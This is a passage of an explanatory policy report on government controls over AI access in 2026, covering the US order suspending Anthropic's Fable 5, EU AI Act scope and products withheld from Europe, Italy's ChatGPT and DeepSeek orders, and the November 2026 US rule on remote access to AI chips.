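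The order's effect on an American in Paris is less clear. Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, wherever they were, which would let the American keep using the models. But Axios reported that the controls applied to any location outside the United States, and the regulations define an export as sending an item out of the country "in any manner". If access counted as an export, Anthropic might also have needed a licence to serve the American.

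The R Street Institute concludes that the deemed export rule made compliance "completely impossible", because people signing up for an AI service don't normally give their nationality and an American could still forward the model's answers to a foreigner. This is convincing for a 90-minute deadline. To check 10 million users in that time, Anthropic would have had to process about 1,850 a second, all with the right documents to hand. With several weeks to prepare, it could have checked at least some of its users.

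### The privacy policy that came too early and too late

Many people thought that Anthropic was preparing to do this, because it had changed its privacy policy to allow more identity checks. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that the new policy covered government ID and biometric data, and speculated that the aim was to bring back the two models. HSF Kramer assumed something similar and noted that Anthropic could now collect information on citizenship and nationality.

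The dates don't fit this explanation. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before the order and a day before the models came out. An Anthropic engineer also denied any connection, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*.

The policy would still have given Anthropic a basis for asking some users for documents, but only from 8 July, when it took effect, a week after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* shows that it covered only consumer accounts and that business customers and developers who use the API have separate terms, so Anthropic would have needed another arrangement for them. Even then, a driving licence wouldn't have been enough, because, as Gizmodo notes, most US states don't show citizenship on it.

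### Would a longer deadline have helped?

With two or three weeks' notice, Anthropic could have asked companies to confirm which of their employees were US citizens or permanent residents. It could have offered passport checks to individuals who wanted to keep Fable 5. Many Americans would probably have refused the check or never completed it, but some businesses and government agencies could have avoided an interruption.

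A later deadline would also have given the two sides time to examine the jailbreak before the ban began. Anthropic trained its new classifier in little more than two weeks, so a delay of that length might have made the order unnecessary. But if the danger had been real, the delay would have given hostile users time to get what they wanted. Commerce could have reduced this risk by requiring a location block immediately and nationality checks later.

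A longer deadline might not have changed much. The order was in force for 18 days, and in that time Anthropic didn't restore either model for Americans who could prove their citizenship. It may have thought a nationality check wasn't worth building for an order it expected to negotiate away. A company under a permanent nationality rule would have more reason to build one.

### GPT-5.6 and the warning to other developers

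On the day of the trusted-partner exemption, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners. According to HSF Kramer, the administration had asked for the staggered release while it looked into security concerns. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected to offer the models more widely within weeks.

Two weeks after its main competitor, Anthropic, lost its best models overnight, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit access to GPT-5.6. The government didn't publicly impose an export control on the model. The limit was easier to apply than the one on Anthropic because OpenAI started with a few approved organisations instead of having to remove foreigners from a service already open to the public.

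In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under-secretary in charge of BIS, defended the order before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied it was a response to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and attributed it to the government's own assessment of the risks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler explained that they didn't have to approve an is-informed letter, and they had not reviewed this one.

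When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A threat like this makes it hard for a developer to refuse a government request to delay a release, even though the executive order creates no licensing requirement.

### Emergency power or arbitrary power

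Defenders of the order argue that export controls have always applied to software and intangible technology as well as physical goods. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out this case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describing a frontier model as the kind of technology with both civilian and military uses that the controls are meant for. If a jailbreak really had given foreign hackers a new weapon, a months-long public consultation would have been far too slow.

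This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but it doesn't justify every use of one. The R Street Institute objects that Commerce acted without notice or published criteria, and against only one of several companies whose models could do the same things. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, which made it harder to believe that the government had acted only on technical grounds.

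Anthropic didn't oppose government control in principle. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein similarly wants Congress to set clear standards and a defined process. Members of both parties in Congress had doubts about how BIS was working. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

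Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a broader change from controlling who possesses a technology to controlling who uses it. Under this approach, the provider has to identify its users, watch for misuse and decide whom to refuse, and it may have commercial reasons to be lenient. In June, Anthropic instead blocked far more people than the government had asked it to. Any provider that can't tell which users are barred has a strong reason to do the same, because serving a barred user risks criminal penalties, while blocking too many people only loses sales.

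The order also showed foreign customers that they could lose access to an American model overnight, without the government having to explain why. European officials, among others, complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

There appears to have been no second public order against an AI model by early December 2026. Is-informed letters are private, so Commerce may have sent another. The public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it within hours. A developer that received one before releasing a model could comply without its customers knowing.

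## The EU AI Act, national bans and products withheld from Europe

In June 2026, the US government stopped Anthropic, a US company, from serving people abroad. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to foreign companies because people in Europe use their AI. Unlike a foreign broker, a foreign AI developer doesn't need a licence to sell in the EU, but it has to follow the Act or keep its product out. Meta, Apple and others have kept products out, some for a few months and some for much longer, mostly because of other European laws.

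### When the Act applies to a foreign company

The Act distinguishes models, which are components such as GPT-5, from systems, which are products built on them, such as chatbots. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, a provider outside the EU can come under the Act in three ways. The 2026 amendments left all three unchanged.

The first is placing a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as an API, a cloud service, a phone app and a downloadable file. A model can also count as placed on the market if the developer uses it only internally, for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

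The second is putting a system into service, for example when an American company builds a recruitment tool to order for a bank in Frankfurt.

The third rule depends only on where the output is used. It covers providers outside the EU, and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work), if someone uses their system's output in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) gives the examples of a risk score produced in Lagos for a European lender and a ranking of job applicants produced in Johannesburg for a European employer. Without this rule, a European company could avoid the Act by having the work done abroad. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* points out that the rule covers systems but not general-purpose models.

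The Act doesn't give a detailed test for when someone "uses" an output in the EU. For instance, it's unclear whether a multinational's shared dashboard counts if a manager in Madrid occasionally looks at it. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) notes that a recital, in the law's explanatory preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 doesn't mention intention. Article 2 might therefore cover a company whose output reached the EU by accident, even though the recital's wording would not.

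### Is there an exception for customers who ask first?

Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance contains anything like reverse solicitation. Two other rules do some of the same work.

Under general product law, an online offer makes a product available in the EU if it targets end users there, according to a presentation by the European Commission (2024). Baker McKenzie's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the new responsible economic operator requirement* explains that authorities look at the languages a customer can order in, the means of payment and the places the seller delivers to. A website therefore probably doesn't meet this test just because people in Poland can read it.

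This resembles the solicitation tests in finance, but it depends on the offer rather than on who made the first contact. In the earlier example, a developer in Kraków finds a Canadian AI company's API without any prompting. If the company accepts a Polish billing address and supplies the service, it would struggle to argue that it doesn't supply Poland. The developer's initiative would hardly matter, although it would decide the case in finance.

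The other rule is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which cover duties such as telling people that they are talking to an AI. If a foreign provider's system isn't on the EU market, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" in the EU shouldn't be enough on its own to trigger these duties. National authorities can still object to the output itself.

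The AI Act applies to foreign deployers only if they foresaw that the output would reach the EU. It covers a studio in Seoul that posts a deepfake on the open internet, but not a studio whose clip reaches Europeans through a channel it could neither foresee nor control.

These guidelines don't bind the courts, and they cover only one part of the Act. But their reasoning would help a provider with a serious location block, because a customer in Lyon who gets past it with a VPN is an unauthorised user. It would help much less if the provider's own records showed thousands of such customers, as Binance's did, because use on that scale is foreseeable and more than incidental.

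### When a customer's customers are in Europe

Suppose the Canadian company blocks all EU IP addresses. A software firm in Toronto builds a customer service chatbot on its API and sells the chatbot to shops in Poland. The shoppers' questions reach the Canadian company from the Toronto firm's servers, so the block doesn't stop them.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the model counts as on the EU market as soon as the chatbot is. The Canadian company is then the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties, unless it has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in other companies' products intended for the EU. If it has, the Toronto firm counts as the model's provider instead.

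An IP block alone probably doesn't meet this test, because it places no limits on what customers may build. A sentence in the contract would help the company's legal position more, although it wouldn't physically stop anyone.

A provider has to document how the model works and publish a summary of its training data. The Toronto firm may not have the information to do either, so in practice it would need to choose another model or stay out of Europe.

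The test also gives companies a reason to put an exclusion in their terms and then ignore it. The guidelines don't address a provider that forbids European use in its terms but knowingly earns money from it. Binance's terms similarly excluded Americans, but US authorities looked at what the company actually did.

### A representative in the EU and one supervisor

Article 54 of the Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's documentation, answers the regulator's questions and must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the rules. This gives the regulator someone to contact, but the requirement is much weaker than a licence because no one has to approve the provider first.

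Providers of open-source models don't need a representative in the EU unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. DeepSeek's R1 falls below that threshold. The Chinese company built it on a model with 37 billion parameters active at a time, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The European Commission's rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts that training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but if it doesn't, a widely used Chinese open-source model may have no one in Europe who is accountable for it.

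The Commission, acting through its AI Office, is the only supervisor of general-purpose models in the EU. A model developer therefore has the same regulator whether it opens an office in Dublin, in Berlin or nowhere in the EU, whereas a broker could choose Cyprus and its 13 supervisors.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the AI Office's role. The office now also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include law enforcement, some financial services and regulated products. National authorities still supervise most other systems. Each authority polices what companies sell in its own country, so this isn't home-state supervision either.

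A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Under the brokers' directive, a host regulator also had to go to another authority first, but it could eventually act alone. Under the Act, the AI Office has exclusive competence, so a national authority that disagreed with it could act only under another law.

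Central supervision makes enforcement depend on the AI Office. The regulation provides for the office to have adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so later budgets will determine its staff numbers. Its officials can enter a company's premises only in the EU, so a developer with no office there could be asked for documents and fined, but not inspected.

### What was in force by December 2026

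The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to fine providers of these models | 2 August 2026 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
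| Machine-readable marking by generative systems already on sale in August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on sale in August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test the model and require the provider to withdraw it. The AI Office has so far worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when these fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

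None of these fines was possible when companies first withheld AI products from Europe. GovAI's researchers mostly blamed data protection law for the delays, and Apple blamed competition law.

### Llama and a limit written into a licence

In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU. It cited the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta was then in a dispute with European data protection authorities about training AI on its users' posts.

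Llama 3.2 followed in September. Europeans could use its two small text models. For the two larger models, which could read images, Meta's acceptable use policy gave no rights to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had a similar clause, which covered every model in the family because they could all process images.

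The limit was mostly contractual. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, lets developers block downloads from EU internet addresses, and Meta did this on its official pages, but other people soon posted copies without the block. No reliable count exists of Europeans who used the models anyway, and Meta doesn't appear to have sued any of them. A company with a legal department had more reason to respect the clause than a student, much as large Chinese companies are warier of resold Claude access than individual programmers.

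Meta also exempted the end users of products that contain the models. An American company could therefore build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in France, while a French company couldn't build the same app. The clause put European developers at a disadvantage without keeping the model's capabilities from European consumers.

**This exception probably also leaves Meta responsible under the AI Act.** To pass its duties to the American company, Meta would have to exclude the model's use in the EU even inside other companies' products, but its licence expressly allows such use. The models were on the market before August 2025, so Meta would have until August 2027 to comply. The Llama licence is also unlikely to count as open source under the European Commission's guidelines, which require a free and open-source licence to let anyone interested obtain the model. Even checks on users mustn't unfairly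 discriminate by country of origin.

### Apple and a limit built into the device

Apple has much more control over its products than Meta has over a file it has published. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would not release several features in the EU that year, including its Apple Intelligence assistant tools. It cited the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rival products work with their systems.

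Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones at the end of March 2025. Until then, Apple blocked it only on iPhones that were in the EU and whose owner's Apple account was also registered there, so American visitors to the EU and Europeans travelling outside it could still use it. Binance also let customers through if they passed one of two checks, but Apple did so on purpose, to avoid disrupting travellers. Because Apple controls the device, the operating system and the account, its limit was harder to get round than a website's IP check. There are no good figures on how many people got round it.

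In June 2026, Apple announced a new assistant, Siri AI, and withheld it from European iPhones and iPads. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* says EU regulators rejected every solution the company proposed for supporting rival assistants safely. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported that Apple gave no date for a European release. In October, Europeans were still waiting and the talks had stalled, according to *Apple-KI* (2026) in the Austrian newspaper Heute.

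Apple planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Mac computers and its Vision headset. Data protection law and the AI Act apply to Macs as well as iPhones, while the DMA's special duties apply to the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not the Mac's. This is good evidence that Apple withheld Siri AI from the iPhone because of the DMA. Apple may still have had a choice, though. It may have preferred withholding Siri AI to opening the iPhone to rivals on the regulators' terms.

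### Which products arrived later

Many products that companies withheld from the EU arrived within a year:

| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023 in most countries | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 in the US and UK | May 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |
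| Multimodal Llama models | September 2024 | Licence still excluded EU developers in April 2025 |
| Siri AI on iPhones | Announced in June 2026 | Still withheld in October 2026 |

These are famous cases, so they aren't a fair sample. GovAI's larger count suggests that nearly nine in ten releases reached the EU on time. Some releases were also late in the UK, which has left the EU but kept a similar data protection law, so not every European delay is due to EU rules.

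Google postponed Bard after the Irish data protection regulator said it had received too little information, and launched it after adding privacy controls. It is harder to identify any change in the law or the product that explains when the delay of Apple Intelligence ended.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy imposed the best-known national ban, before the AI Act existed. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT, told people too little about it and didn't check users' ages. ChatGPT had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details earlier that month.

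The Garante didn't tell Italian networks to block anything. OpenAI complied by geoblocking the country itself and refunding paying customers.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data, given Europeans a form to object to this use, and let users keep their conversations out of training. Italian users also had to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. This age check was about as weak as the "I agree" boxes on brokers' websites, because children under 13 could also click the button.

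In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the original conduct and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, which implies revenue of about €0.8 million. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had made its 2023 changes to get back into Italy, more than a year and a half before the Garante fined it.

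The Garante could act alone partly because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time. OpenAI later established one in Dublin, and the Irish regulator then took the lead under EU data protection law. So a company can choose its main privacy supervisor by choosing where to put its European headquarters, as brokers did with Cyprus. It can't do this under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

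### What the block did to Italian programmers

The sudden ban let economists compare Italians with people who kept their access. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky collected hourly coding output from more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how output changed in Italy and subtracted the change in other European countries over the same days. If output fell by 10% in Italy and 4% elsewhere, for example, they would attribute six percentage points of the fall to the ban.

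They estimated that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

To study evasion, they used daily data on Google searches and on the anonymity network Tor. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that had matched the real one before the ban. After the ban, searches for tools for getting round blocks, such as VPNs, and the use of Tor rose significantly in the real Italy compared with the synthetic one. This is good evidence that many Italians looked for a way back to ChatGPT within days. It doesn't show how many succeeded, because someone who searches for a VPN may not install one or may want it for something else.

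The evidence for the drop in output is much weaker. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 users and also measured code quality. During the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A 50% fall was surprisingly large for a tool only four months old. The larger study is better evidence, and it shows that the ban had small, mixed and short-lived effects on programmers.

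### DeepSeek's answer to the same authority

In January 2025, the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante found this answer completely unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

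Taking an app out of a store keeps out new users but doesn't delete it from phones that already have it. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so other companies could run the model on European servers without sending data to China. This may even have suited the Garante, which was worried about the data and not about what the model could do. The order would have been nearly useless, though, as a way to deny Italians the model's capabilities.

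OpenAI negotiated and returned to Italy in four weeks, while DeepSeek at first denied that it had to answer. OpenAI wanted to sell subscriptions in Europe and, like most American companies, was exposed to European courts and business partners. DeepSeek gave its app away and had no European office. It did eventually respond to Italy's competition authority, which opened a separate case about false answers and closed it in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

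Other authorities also tried to use the app stores. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged both companies to consider removing it. In India, app stores have removed foreign crypto exchanges' apps at the government's request.

### Regulators who couldn't test the models

In the spring of 2026, European officials wanted access to models that companies were sharing with only a small group. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, which had unusual hacking abilities, only to selected partners. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being pressed.

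Britain's AI Security Institute was the only European authority that had tested Mythos directly. The UK has no law as powerful as the EU's AI Act, so the institute depended on Anthropic's cooperation, but it still had more access to the model than the EU did.

This is partly because the Commission couldn't enforce its right to evaluate models until August 2026. It can now fine a provider that refuses an evaluation. But this right covers only providers that have placed a general-purpose model on the EU market. Supplying Mythos to a single European bank would probably count. If a developer kept a model entirely out of the EU, the Commission could request an evaluation but not require one.

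This is a serious gap for dangerous capabilities. The Act's scope makes sense for protecting people from products they use, since a model that no one in Europe uses can't mislead a European customer. But a hacker in another country could use the same model against a hospital in Lisbon, and the Portuguese government might never have examined it. Giving more officials access also increases the risk of a leak. Journalists asked the Commission how it would keep a model like Mythos from leaking, and its spokesperson gave no details.

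### Does withholding a product give companies leverage?

A company that withholds a popular product can make a regulator's job harder. Customers see friends abroad using it, the company tells them which law to blame, and politicians come under pressure to relax the law. Apple followed this pattern in its announcement about Siri AI, where it named the DMA in the first lines and said it was deeply disappointed for its European users.

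The Commission usually replies that withholding a product is the company's own choice. When Apple withheld its features in 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the decision an open declaration that Apple was using AI to disable competition where it was already strong. A company that withholds a product also loses sales and gives rivals time to win its customers.

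The evidence that companies have leverage over regulators is mixed. Regulators had the stronger position when OpenAI changed ChatGPT to return to Italy and when Google changed Bard. Neither Apple nor the Commission had conceded over Siri AI as of October 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules after companies lobbied for a delay. But the postponed rules covered high-risk uses, which had little to do with the products in the table above, and the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

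A regulator's leverage over a company probably depends on how easily customers can switch to a rival. Someone who can't use one chatbot can open another in a minute, so the first chatbot's developer has good reason to settle quickly. An iPhone owner who wants Siri AI would have to buy a Mac or switch to a rival's phone, so Apple can wait longer.

Developers of the most capable models have a different kind of leverage, because the Commission needs their cooperation on testing. Before August 2026, a company that found the Commission difficult could decline to meet again about it. A company with no European customers for the model can still decline, which gives developers some reason to release a dangerous model elsewhere first.

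## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

A company that can't use a foreign AI model can train its own if it has enough computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited these rentals since 19 November 2026.

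The rule applies when a company rents chips in bulk to train or run models. It does not govern who may prompt a model, so it doesn't cover someone in Shanghai who asks a chatbot a question.

### Which data centres need a licence

The rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a company to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain customers. These are customers with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, and customers whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of their corporate group, has its headquarters in one of these places.

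The rule covers data centres "wherever located", so one in Norway with a large Chinese customer is covered. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described the restrictions as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). TPP is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s.

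At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s could do the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek's R1 in about four months. A model that needed 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. The threshold therefore lets a patient company train a fairly capable model, but not one that needs the largest amounts of computing power.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work across a network. A customer could still rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected operators. That would work well for small experiments or for answering users' questions, but it would be awkward for training one large model because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

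BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop. Some Chinese companies, including ByteDance, run large recommender systems and also develop AI models. The same chips can do both, so an operator that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is using them for.

### What operators have to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security's text requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. This duty is wider than the licence test. A Chinese investor with 20% of a customer isn't normally its parent, so the stake alone shouldn't create a licence requirement, but the operator still has to look for it.

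The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. An operator that never asks who owns its biggest customer therefore has little protection from liability. It still has more than a bank has under OFAC's sanctions rules, because OFAC can penalise a company that had no reason to know it was violating them.

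The duty to get a licence continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre starts serving a covered customer later, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if it wasn't part of the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Those that do neither "face future export restrictions".

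### A condition on the chip

BIS had long held that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, and the June order against Anthropic left unsettled whether the same was true of providing AI models. The November rule largely avoids that question by regulating the chip.

Shipping a chip to Malaysia is an export, and BIS has long required licences for exports that will serve particular purposes, such as building missiles. The new rule also requires a licence when the exported chips will supply a lot of computing power to companies from the listed countries. BIS still licenses the shipment, although remote use is the reason it needs a licence.

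Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so a chip on its way to Malaysia may never enter the United States. US export rules still cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this provision's worldwide scope. A covered American chip also remains under the rule when it is put into a foreign-made server.

A change of customer after delivery is harder to fit into this approach, because the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner. BIS can rely on its definition of a transfer within a foreign country, which includes a change in how someone uses an item. This argument is weakest for services that began before 19 November, because nothing about them changed when the rule came into force. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier services "contestable".

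*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia, because the chips never leave the United States and so there is no export to attach a condition to.

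The Bureau of Industry and Security had used a similar method in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews licences to sell certain chips to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the requirements cover the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access. They also cap total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

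### A Singapore company with a Chinese parent

Suppose a group based in Shenzhen owns a company headquartered in Singapore. The Singapore company wants to use 1,000 H100s at a Malaysian operator's data centre in Malaysia.

Before the rule, the Singapore company could rent the chips without a US licence, although it would have needed one to buy them because the controls on sales already depended on the buyer's ultimate parent.

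The rental now needs a licence too, because a thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, and the customer's parent is in China. This applies even though the customer is registered in Singapore and the chips stay in Malaysia. If the operator orders new chips for this customer, the exporter needs the licence, provided it knows about the arrangement. If the chips are already in Malaysia, the operator needs it. BIS decides case by case, so it could approve the rental.

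Small changes to the example can alter the result. The table assumes that the data centre has no other customers from the listed countries.

| Change to the example | Does serving the customer need a licence under this rule? |
|---|---|
| The customer rents 500 chips | No, because 7.9 million TPP is under the threshold |
| It rents 500 chips in each of two linked data centres | Yes, because BIS adds them together |
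| The ultimate parent is in Tokyo | No |
| The operator is American | Yes |
| The chips only recommend videos | No, if the recommender exemption applies |
| The service began before the rule | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |

The harder cases involve companies that hide or change their ownership. The rule also covers indirect access, such as the Singapore company renting through a local cloud firm. But the data centre's operator might see only the cloud firm, much as Binance saw only a broker whose sub-accounts belonged to other people. The Shenzhen group could also move its headquarters to Singapore. The operator would then have to judge whether the move was real, and might not be able to tell from a company register.

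### Five countries and an exception for American companies

A separate part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

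Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. BIS may trust American companies more because it can punish them more easily. But the exemption gives them a commercial advantage, which makes the rule look less like a pure security measure to the countries affected.

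The exception covers only the requirement for these five countries. An American operator in Malaysia still needs a licence to supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese-owned customer.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Those countries could face restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Commerce could also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

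Two Singaporean ministries said they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). If China penalised companies for complying with the US rule, a data centre operator could be unable to satisfy both governments.

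### Can a data centre check customers like a bank?

Governments make banks check their customers because banks see transactions that officials don't. BIS is relying on data centre operators for the same reason. They know who signed the contract, who pays the bill and how many chips the customer uses. Large rentals are also few enough to examine individually, unlike millions of retail bank accounts or AI subscriptions. It is reasonable to ask a customer that wants 760 or more H100s about its owners.

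But a bank can lose its licence, and its regulator can inspect it. A data centre in Malaysia doesn't need an American licence to operate, and BIS can't send inspectors there without local cooperation. BIS's main leverage is its control over the next shipment of chips, so operators that plan to expand have a much stronger reason to comply than those that already have all the chips they need.

The timing is different too. A foreign bank that deals in dollars usually needs an American bank to complete its payments, so the United States can cut it off at almost any time. But chips keep working for years after delivery, and BIS cannot turn them off.

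Banks also see more of what their customers do. A bank knows a payment's sender, recipient and amount, whereas a data centre operator may know only that a customer's chips are busy. This difference matters little for the main test, which depends on ownership and volume, but a lot for the recommender exemption, which depends on what the chips are computing.

### What came before

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes it as a framework for the global spread of AI models and large clusters of chips. The rule would have put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and arms-embargoed countries and Macau would have remained largely shut out.

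Data centre operators could avoid some of the caps by becoming "validated end users", a trusted status that came with security obligations. The rule also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless those weights were open.

Companies would have had to comply with the earlier rule from 15 May 2025, according to JD Supra (2025), a site that publishes law firms' briefings. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it, including the control on model weights.

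The Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips Malaysia could receive, even if every customer was harmless. The November rule sets no national cap but requires someone to know who the large customers are. This fits the stated worry about Chinese companies better, as long as the ownership checks work.

The government had also considered making cloud companies check their customers directly. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* covers measures for such companies. In January 2024, Commerce proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some training of large AI models, but it hadn't finalised this when Biden left office. The proposal covered American providers and their foreign resellers, so it would have missed a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips, but the November rule can reach such a company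 through its chips.

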